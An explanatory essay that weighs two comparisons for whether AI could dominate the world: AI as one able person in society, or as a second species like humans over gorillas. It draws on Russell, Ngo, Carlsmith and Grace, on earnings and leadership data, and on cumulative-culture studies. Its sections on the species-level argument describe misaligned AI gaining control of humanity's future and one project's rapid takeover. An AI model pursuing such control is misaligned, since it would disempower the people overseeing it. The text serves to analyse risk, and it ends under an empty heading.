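# One Person in Society or One Species Among Many: Two Comparisons for AI Dominance

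## What are the two comparisons, and what does each predict about AI?

People who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could come to dominate the world often reason from one of two precedents, which suggest opposite answers. The individual-level comparison likens an AI to one person in human society. Even the most capable person does not rule society alone, so people who make this comparison tend to expect that an AI would not rule either. The species-level comparison likens AI to *Homo sapiens*, which came to dominate the other animals. People who make this comparison tend to expect that humans would end up in the position those animals are in now.

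In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to predict it. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of such a class. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Taking the inside view means starting from the details of their own project, such as the drawings, the builder and the delivery date for the tiles. The two comparisons put AI into different reference classes, and much of the dispute is about which class it belongs in.

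### The species-level argument

The worry behind this comparison is older than the computer. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of writing about evolving machines, the most prominent theme is the fear that machines might displace humankind as the dominant intelligent species. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler was among those who raised the prospect of people ending up as the machines' servants. A step-by-step version of the argument runs:

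1. Humans control the fate of other animals.
2. They have that control because their cognitive abilities are superior.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.
4. When a newcomer surpasses humans in the abilities that gave them control, control passes to the newcomer.

Conclusion: humans will lose control of their fate to AI.

The outline adapts AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. A further conclusion of the wiki version is that the future will lose most of its value. That step needs its own defence, since an AI that took control might in principle use that control well.

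Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made gorillas the stock example. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he remarked that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered gorillas would probably wish they had not. He called this the gorilla problem in a talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and returned to it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Russell says of the gorillas, "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

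In the example, people clear a forest because they want the land or the timber, not out of malice toward the gorillas that happen to live there. Russell likewise worries about a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. He dismisses the film plot in which machines spontaneously turn evil.

A later statement of the argument, in Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), ends more cautiously. Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they face the problem of retaining power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He presents this as the puzzle behind a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. As a possible solution, Russell proposes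 machines that are easier to control because they stay uncertain about what people want.

The argument got its other name from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) he called it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can.) Ngo traces human control to the intelligence that lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and he expects AIs eventually to do better at the tasks through which people exert that control. He thought this short form leaned on vague concepts, so he defended a longer one with four claims:

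- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards.
- The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo hedges the whole chain, claiming only a significant chance that all this will happen unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The two claims about goals expand on a condition that his short form states only briefly, that the AIs' goals conflict with human ones and they do not want to obey people. The four-step outline adapted from AI Impacts has no premise about what an AI would want. Gorillas are in trouble because people want things that conflict with what gorillas need, and an AI without such conflicting aims could be far cleverer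 than people and still leave them alone. In the report's conclusion, Ngo gives three reasons for expecting conflict: many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, human desires are complex, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate for capturing those desires.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues from a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He concludes, "That's scary." He likes this as an intuition pump, a prompt that makes a worry vivid, but says the logic is far from airtight. He explained why in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), using a version with chimpanzees. In that version, the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because of a difference in intelligence, more than in strength, so if chimpanzees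 could have chosen whether to build humans, they should have been careful. But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

Carlsmith therefore treats the species comparison as background. His report's main argument has six premises and concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, accurately represent what power over humans would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy. His estimates of the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, about 5% at first and more than 10% in 2022, are not based on counting species.

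Some writers still use the comparison, and others dispute it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, takes as a premise that intelligence gave humans dominion over the planet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison itself. They argue that utopians and doomsayers both treat AI as akin to a separate species, when it is a tool that people can and should keep under control.

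### The individual-level argument

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page on the species argument, also assembled much of the material for the opposite case. The argument below draws on Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, though the numbering and wording are not hers:

1. Very able people live in human society, and they do not take it over.
2. An AI somewhat abler than any person would enter that same society.
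3. Its extra ability would win it roughly the kind of advantage that extra ability wins a person.

Conclusion: such an AI would not take over society either.

A person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights. For AI systems "entering the same society" (premise 2), Grace expects any power that comes from dealing with society to depend on similar permissions. These systems would also draw on the same knowledge and technology as everyone else, with no separate civilisation of their own to fall back on.

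Grace sketches what the world might look like if this is right. Each AI system contributes more to technology than the best human geniuses do, but less than society as a whole. Many people and firms buy the systems' work, and the proceeds go to the systems' human owners. The systems generally have no private fortunes, nor any large body of technology that others lack, and people still hold the property and the offices.

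The word "somewhat" limits the conclusion. Grace is writing about systems a little more capable than the most capable human, whereas Ngo and Carlsmith are writing about AIs *much* more intelligent than people. Someone could consistently accept the individual-level argument for the first kind of system and the species-level argument for the second. Grace allows that AI systems might take power in the long run as they grow more powerful, if nothing else about their situation changes. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, and doubts only that anyone has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

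The species-level argument does not predict how quickly AI would become dominant. Grace's outline of the usual case for AI risk allows for either a rapid catastrophe or a slow one, in which AI systems gather resources until they control the future. The argument does predict who wins when interests clash. The AI Impacts page describes human dominance in terms of land. When humans and other animals want to use it differently, humans tend to get their way. By analogy, the argument predicts that when people and AI systems want different things from the same land or energy supply, the AI systems will usually get their way.

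### Where the arguments differ

The individual-level argument concerns one agent, while the species-level argument concerns a very large group, since no one person is responsible for the gorillas' predicament. Carlsmith grants that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries, companies and cultures, and he lists this among the ways that talk of "agents more intelligent than humans" might mislead. The group also includes past generations. Through cumulative culture, people hand on knowledge and techniques and improve them over generations, beyond what one mind could invent. A logger's chainsaw, for example, depends on the work of many earlier inventors.

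Both comparisons depend on what someone counts as one AI. It could be a single running copy of a program, the model (the trained system from which many copies run), everything one company operates, or all the AIs in the world together. One copy looks more like a person, and all AIs together look more like a species.

The two arguments also differ in who AI's opponents are. An exceptionally able person lives among peers who speak the same language and can hire her, outvote her, copy her ideas or join forces against her. In the individual-level argument, AI is one more participant in human society, and people can restrain it by all the usual means. Animals are outside human society, so a gorilla cannot buy back the forest, sue the logging company or learn forestry from it. In the species-level argument, humans are to AI as gorillas are to humans, so the usual means of restraint no longer work.

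"Dominance" can mean two things. One is ruling everyone, as a world dictator would, by issuing orders that the rest obey. The other is deciding the fate of another group. Humans dominate gorillas in the second sense but not the first. They give gorillas no orders, and no government represents all humans, yet gorillas can live only where human activity leaves them room. The species-level argument requires dominance only in this second sense.

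Definitions of power in this literature mostly fit the second sense. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of others' objectives and actions. A group can have this power over outsiders without having a leader. Carlsmith fears the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity, possibly through the combined effect of many systems, and says he is less focused than some other writers on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" fits the first sense, since it means a lead large enough to let its holder control the world. Grace warns that "control" and "power" are vague in most versions of the argument, and that control need not be zero-sum, so one party can sometimes gain control without another losing any.

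The comparisons raise two separate questions, whether a single AI could rule everyone and whether AIs together could displace humans. A person can answer no to the first and yes to the second. Human history is an example of this, because no one person rules humanity, yet humans together decide what happens to gorillas.

### Two pictures of how AI might grow

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the future of AI in 2008, represent the two main rival expectations. Hanson, an economist, expects AI to speed up the whole economy, with the gains spread over many projects, none of which dominates. A post on the economics site Econlib describes his side as "gradual and decentralized". Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, takes seriously the prospect of a local takeover, in which one AI project starts small and quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. This would happen through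 an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly, which MIRI, the research institute that published the debate as a book, nicknames "foom".

A local takeover combines elements of both comparisons. It involves a single agent, as in the individual-level argument, but that agent becomes as dominant over everyone else as humans are over other animals. Anyone who expects a local takeover must think that a single project can do alone what took a whole species.

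Hanson's argument uses some terms from economics. A growth mode is his term for a long period with a roughly steady growth rate, such as foraging, farming or industry, and he asks whether AI might start another. A spillover occurs when an innovation passes from its maker to others, whether they copy it, buy it, read about it, steal it or hire the people who know it. Spillovers make a local takeover harder, because a project whose discoveries soon reach its rivals has trouble staying far ahead of them.

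## How much power does intelligence give one person within society?

The individual-level argument depends on the claim that being much cleverer than everyone else gives a person advantages but nothing close to control. In support, Grace argues that human power comes mostly from society rather than from a person's own intelligence, and points out that clever people seem to get little extra money and influence. Data from the Nordic countries and the United States test the second point more thoroughly than the figures she cites.

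### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence did produce much of what Bob enjoys, but those benefits reached him through cumulative culture, from Alice and everyone who came between them. Bob can also use the internet and a bank to coordinate with far more people than Alice, whose best opportunity might be an occasional meeting of several tribes to trade.

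Alice and Bob live in different societies, so the example shows only that a person's society can matter more than their intelligence. Grace also thinks a genius doesn't have a huge advantage over their neighbours, since geniuses today live much like other people. Most of what is good in a person's life comes from a shared stock of technology, and their work pays for a tiny piece of it. Someone twice as clever as anyone else could perhaps afford a larger piece, such as a bigger house or more flights, but they would not get medicines or phones twice as good as the ones on sale to everybody. They would have to invent those themselves, and even twice what one person usually adds to the total stock is almost nothing.

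Grace therefore expects a slightly superhuman AI to have no large private stock of technology. She sees no more reason for it to build one up than for a household to.

Grace suspects that many people instead imagine a single entity, a little cleverer than a human, that is soon using technology a little better than human technology. She thinks they are confusing what a human does with what a human society does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. Their success in producing a fantastic new weapon is no reason to expect a better one from a single mind slightly superior to any of theirs, and she puts the error at a factor of about 100,000. John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, joined the project, and it still took that many people several years. Grace finds it plausible that the project would have needed twice as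 many person-years without certain people, but those people seem to her more likely to be the ones who ran things than the ones who did the science.

The figure of 100,000 is a rough guide at best. Most of those people built and operated plants, so the figure overstates how much thinking a smarter mind would have to replace. But thinking alone could not have enriched the uranium without the plants. The comparison also assumes a single mind, whereas a developer who ran 100,000 copies of an AI would have a workforce of the same size.

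Grace allows for an exception, because some achievements depend on the best single mind and not on the total effort. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Human society as a whole then cannot solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of society at that task. The Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison for such problems too, but here it leads people to underestimate the AI.

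### Income and wealth

Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The average is set at 100, and about 2% of people score above 130. The earnings figure probably comes from a 2007 study by Jay Zagorsky, an economist at Ohio State University, since Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth* gives the same range when describing his work.

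Zagorsky used a long-running American survey of 7,403 people who had taken an armed forces aptitude test in 1980 and answered questions about their finances in 2004. Each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. Over 30 points, that comes to $6,060 to $18,480, which rounds to Grace's range. The range therefore appears to come from multiplying an average slope by 30, so it would miss any steeper rise in income near the top of the IQ scale.

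A chart in Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* shows a correlation of 0.30 between test scores and income. Squaring that gives 0.09, so differences in test scores statistically account for about 9% of the variation in income.

Wealth may be closer to power than a salary is, because people with assets can buy companies or fund campaigns. Zagorsky studied 7,403 Americans and found no relationship between IQ and wealth. People who scored 105 had a higher average net worth than people who scored 110, and the chance of having missed a payment rose with IQ. But a sample that size includes few very rich people, so it is weak evidence about fortunes large enough to buy political influence.

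### Executives, politicians and top earners

Swedish records come closer to measuring power. For decades Sweden's armed forces gave nearly every man a written test of cognitive ability at about 18, and researchers can link the scores to later careers. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) linked the two for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. They also had each man's height and a psychologist's rating of his noncognitive ability, which covers traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

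The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and was paid more than 99.9% of the population. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% in cognitive ability. They ranked higher in noncognitive ability, with the median executive ahead of 92% of men. A centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point in the selection of chief executives.

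With all three traits combined, the median large-company executive was ahead of 95% of men. But for every large-company executive, more than 100 men in lower management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median executive. Large-company executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after adjustment for the three traits. The traits therefore account for about a tenth of the pay premium on the logarithmic scale that economists use for pay. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

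Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians. On the nine-point scale for cognitive ability, the average man scored 5.1. Men who ran for a municipal council and lost averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament thus scored 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, or about 13 IQ points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of all men would outscore the average member.

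In Sweden, elected politicians outscored the general population on ability by more than the slight difference Grace describes, and the gap grew with the importance of the office. Ability also seems to matter in its own right, not just as a sign of a privileged family, because elected politicians outscored their own brothers by 70% as much as they outscored the general population.

The table compares these numbers with those for other professions in 2011. The scores are averages for men born between 1951 and 1980.

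| Occupation in Sweden, 2011 | Cognitive score (1–9) | Average yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Doctors score a full point higher than legislators, and they earn a third as much as the executives of the larger companies. But many doctors presumably never wanted to run a company or a country, so career data may understate how much power ability could bring someone determined to get it. Preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Of the men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive, a third had gone into management, where the top job is chief executive, and hardly any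 of them reached that job at a large company.

Researchers disagree about whether ability still matters among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong relationship between ability and wages overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them. This matched the researchers' expectation that family background and accumulated advantages count for more than ability at the top.

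The plateau does not appear in neighbouring Finland or Norway. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rises increasingly steeply toward the top of the earnings distribution. He then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on records of over 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the steep rise appears in both countries, and men with the lowest scores are almost absent among the top earners. In his first draft, Terviö called the contrast with Sweden a mystery. Because the contrary evidence comes from two countries and far larger samples, I would not rely much on the Swedish plateau.

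The dispute is also more about how intelligence changes with pay than about how intelligent the best-paid men are. In all three countries, their average intelligence is about one standard deviation above the mean, and roughly one man in six scores that high.

Terviö also looked at the wages of the 1% of Finnish men with the highest test scores. Between the ages of 35 and 45, their wages were in the national top 1% in about 11% of the years. That is a large advantage, although men of that age earn more than average anyway, and Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible. Even so, these men were outside the top 1% in nearly nine years out of ten. He also cites a study of invention, which adds to the shared stock of technology. In that study, about 7% of the men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than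 1% of those below the median.

### People at the extreme top

The highest score on the Swedish scale covers the top 4% of test takers, so it does not distinguish a capable engineer from someone like John von Neumann. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, follows people with much rarer ability, who did exceptionally well before the age of 13 on the SAT, an exam meant for college applicants.

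*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed up 380 people whose scores had put them in the top 0.01% for their age. At an average age of nearly 34, just over half had a doctorate, medical degree or law degree, about 50 times the rate in the general population, and 14.5% held patents, compared with about 1% of American adults. Only about a quarter of the people in the project's earlier groups, which came from the top 1%, had earned doctorates. The paper also cites a study of 1,975 people from those earlier groups, in which the top quarter went on to earn significantly more patents, science doctorates and tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter.

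Some of these people gained a good deal of responsibility. *Who rises to the top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) describes 320 people with one-in-10,000 ability, many of whom held leadership positions in business, law, medicine or science by age 38. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports that, of 1,650 people from the top 1%, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies about four decades after their tests, and 4.1% had earned tenure at a major research university.

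These results are strong evidence against the idea that more intelligence stops helping people succeed above some threshold. They do not isolate the effect of intelligence, since a child who sits a college entrance exam at 12 probably also has ambitious parents or attentive teachers. Any power that comes from a professorship or executive post also depends on other people, who grant these positions and can usually take them away. People with such scores have many rivals, since a country of 330 million has about 33,000 people with one-in-10,000 ability.

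### Hobbes on equality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives the classic account of why superior ability does not turn into personal rule in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people living without government. Some are stronger or quicker-witted than others, but nobody is superior enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest, either through a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger.

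Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body. He argues that prudence is only experience, and that people gain about the same amount of it in the same time. He adds, with some irony, that everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that such contentment is the best sign of an equal distribution.

Hobbes still thought one person could rule. People could escape the dangers of equality by agreeing to obey a sovereign, preferably a monarch. But the monarch's power comes from that agreement and from the subjects who uphold it, so it doesn't depend on the monarch's intelligence. Hobbes's argument for equality relies on the facts that anyone can be killed and that a few people together can overpower any individual. Neither has to be true of an AI. A knife can't stop a program that runs in several data centres, and an alliance of humans protects its members only if their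 combined abilities match the AI's.

Rulers depend on helpers to carry out their orders, on coalitions to keep them in office, and on institutions such as armies and courts. Grace knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a shortage of money, allies or trust.

### Would a much larger gap be different?

The main reply to this evidence is that people differ little in intelligence, since everyone in these studies has a human brain of roughly the same size and speed. Luck, money and connections could easily hide the effect of such small differences, even if a larger difference would outweigh all three. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find little link between height and success because nearly all of them are tall, even though height matters in basketball.

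Grace anticipates this reply and doubts that people are so alike, at least in performance. Her example is chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results. She puts the best and worst human players about 2,000 points apart, and amateur play between 400 and 2,800 points above random moves. The second figure comes from guesses on an online forum. If these numbers are about right, the range among humans is large compared with the range below it. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 2,000 points weaker can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s, roughly when research began, and world champion level only in 1997.

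Chess shows that people can differ enormously at a mental task, though years of practice account for part of the gap. But the reply is about how far ability can extend beyond the best humans, which differences among people don't measure. Chess programs kept improving after 1997, and the best human players no longer have a realistic chance against them.

Intelligence tests also cannot show how much a larger gap would matter, because an IQ score is a ranking. A score of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they are 30% cleverer than average. The scale has no natural place for an AI that outperforms everyone, and multiplying Zagorsky's few hundred dollars per point by a very large number of points would be meaningless.

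The data therefore best fit the case Grace considers, a single AI somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Human careers don't show what happens when the gap in ability is far larger than any between people. The nearest precedent for that is the gap between humans and other animals, and Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human success there either.

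## Did Homo sapiens come to dominate through better brains or shared culture?

According to the species-level argument, humans control other animals because they are cleverer. AI Impacts lists two objections to this claim. One is that more intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to name any sense in which elephants dominate moths. The other is that humans may owe their position to culture more than to the abilities of individuals.

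The elephant example doesn't refute the argument by itself. Elephants and moths seldom want the same things, and someone could reply that intelligence brings control only above some level, which humans passed and elephants didn't. But they would have to explain what changed at that level, and cumulative culture is a leading candidate.

The answer affects what people should expect from AI. If humans came to dominate through better brains, a machine that reasons better than any person might pull ahead of people much as people pulled ahead of chimpanzees, even if it knows only what it has worked out for itself. If humans came to dominate through shared culture, the same machine would be in the position of Alice, Grace's Stone Age genius.

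Today's AI systems are not isolated in this way, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that human culture produced the data on which the most capable systems train. But they also argue that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped give rise to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. Training on human writing gives a system much of what people already know, but to repeat what humans did, AIs would also have to add to that knowledge and pass the additions on.

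### Explorers who starved

European explorers had the same kind of brain as the people whose lands they crossed, but they lacked local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people lived there on fish and on flour from nardoo, a fern that is harmful to eat without the right preparation. They fed the explorers until relations broke down. Burke and Wills then ground nardoo for themselves, probably leaving out steps that make it safe, and both died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party came.

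The explorers were already exhausted and had only a few weeks to reinvent a way of life. Even so, their intelligence was a poor substitute for what a community had learned over generations. The case is not evidence that human brains are unimportant, since the Yandruwandha's ancestors needed them to work out the recipe, and King needed his to fit in with his hosts.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

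Comparing humans with other species is harder, because almost every human grows up in a culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, reduced the problem by testing children aged two and a half, well before school. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks tested understanding of the physical world, including space, quantities and causes. The remaining six tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration.

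If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outscored the apes by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If humans specialise in learning from other people, the children should have led mainly on the social tasks. The table shows the overall results and those for some of the individual tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
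|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did about twice as well on social ones. Much of the social lead comes from the demonstration task, which makes up a third of the social average. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

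Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for living in cultural groups, and that children use those skills to acquire most other distinctively human abilities. They also raise the possibility that humans are better at grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, since the children beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes. The tests might have favoured the children because humans designed and ran them, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with partners of their own species.

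A bigger difficulty is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Adult human brains could therefore still be better than chimpanzees' at physical problems, despite the tie. People pull far ahead later in life, and testing toddlers cannot show how much of that lead comes from teaching and how much from brain maturation.

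### A box with three stages

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) watched groups of animals and groups of children work on a puzzle box over many hours. The box had three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door exposed a modest reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

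Eight groups of children aged three and four had the box for two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children reached the last stage. Four groups of chimpanzees had it for 30 hours each, and only one of the 33 animals got that far. No capuchin monkey did so in 53 hours. The experimenters also trained one female from each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box, but this did not greatly help the rest of her group.

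The children worked on the box together. They gave each other spoken instructions 23 times, copied what they saw, and handed over 215 of the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins gave no such instruction and never volunteered food. The 11 children who received no instruction or gifts and did not copy others all failed to reach the last stage. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity allowed the children to build on earlier solutions.

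A later experiment weakens that conclusion. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 other children of about the same age, one at a time. Each child had at most 20 minutes and nobody to copy, and nine solved all three stages. Children in groups did better on average, mainly because more of them got started. The share who finished was also higher in groups, 43% against 26%, but that difference could easily be chance.

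The solo results are also evidence for better brains. About a quarter of the children solved the box alone within 20 minutes, while only one of 33 chimpanzees solved it in 30 hours, even though they could watch one another. The comparison is imperfect because the chimpanzees had to share the box, and the children had grown up around buttons and dials and had been told about the stickers by an adult. But teaching and copying at the box cannot explain why children working alone still did better.

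### What is distinctive about human culture?

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Under a loose definition, culture is cumulative if a technique improves as individuals copy and modify it. Reindl and colleagues mention Japanese macaques, whose food washing seems to have become more efficient over 60 years. A strict definition also requires that no individual could have invented the resulting technique alone. In 2020, Reindl and colleagues judged that only humans met the strict definition on the evidence then available.

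Two experiments published in 2024 narrowed the apparent gap between humans and other animals in cumulative culture. Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn to open a two-step puzzle box from trained bees, but failed to open it without a trained demonstrator. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a comparable result for chimpanzees. Humans had trained the first demonstrators in both experiments, so the results showed that the animals could learn a skill they could not invent, but not that they could build one up themselves.

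The primatologist Victoria Horner urged caution about the earlier puzzle-box study too, in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. She thought cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species if it exists, but did not think the data showed that chimpanzees lack it altogether.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture stands out because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative. Other animals' traditions may improve only for a while, whereas people keep finding new things to improve. If that is right, an AI that only absorbed human knowledge would lack what makes human culture distinctive. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note a similar weakness in AI systems that learn by imitation, which can only pick up behaviour that somebody has already shown them. When inventing takes a lot of effort, imitation may even displace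 it.

### Do larger groups keep more knowledge?

If culture depends on people learning from one another, the number of learners ought to matter. The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and eventually disappeared from the archaeological record.

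Henrich explains such losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and that person becomes the teacher for the next round. The average change in skill per round is:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

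Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is the typical loss when someone copies the skill, β is how widely the results vary, and ln is the natural logarithm.

In a made-up example where β is 1, a fairly easy skill (α = 5) holds steady if about 83 people share it, while a harder one (α = 7) needs about 620. An island of 200 learners would therefore get better at the easy skill and gradually lose the hard one, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

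Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They cite studies of small societies in which people learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size is not linked to skill if people learn only from their parents or copy the majority. A shrinking population could also make up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising more.

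They count bone points as the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made these points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making things that were harder to make, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters.

Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Two of them, both of food-producing societies, linked larger populations to more complex technology. The other six found no such link once they had allowed for other factors.

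Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply to critics that population size still matters for maintaining skill when people learn mostly from their parents. If people copy the best performer only occasionally, skill changes more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same. The link between population size and skill disappears only if nobody ever seeks out a better teacher, and they cite evidence that people do, such as Aka foragers in central Africa who learn from great hunters. They add that the relevant measure is how many people exchange information, including across group boundaries, rather than a census count.

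The point about parents is convincing because it follows directly from the model. The point about the census is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom. Tasmania is better as an illustration of how a group might lose knowledge than as proof that one did. Henrich and colleagues say that little in the theory depends on that example.

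Experiments can control who learns from whom. In a 2013 study, Maxime Derex and colleagues had students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. All 366 players were men, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They could make arrowheads, a simple task, or work on a more complex one, and could learn from their group. Larger groups improved their techniques more and were less likely to lose them.

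Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014) disputed their method in *Derex et al. reply*. According to his figures, eight of the pairs had nobody working on the complex task by the end, compared with only one of the 16-person groups.

Chance alone would produce a pattern like this. Suppose each player has an 80% chance of ending up on the simple task. The chance that everyone in a group does so is 64% for a pair (0.8 × 0.8) and about 3% for a group of 16. Derex accepts this explanation and says it supports the theory, which predicts that large groups do better mainly because they have more chances to include a skilled person. He found no statistically significant effect of group size on whether an individual took on the complex task. So the experiment supports the idea that larger groups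 are less likely to lose knowledge, but gives little reason to think that group size makes each person more capable.

### Why brains and communication were both necessary

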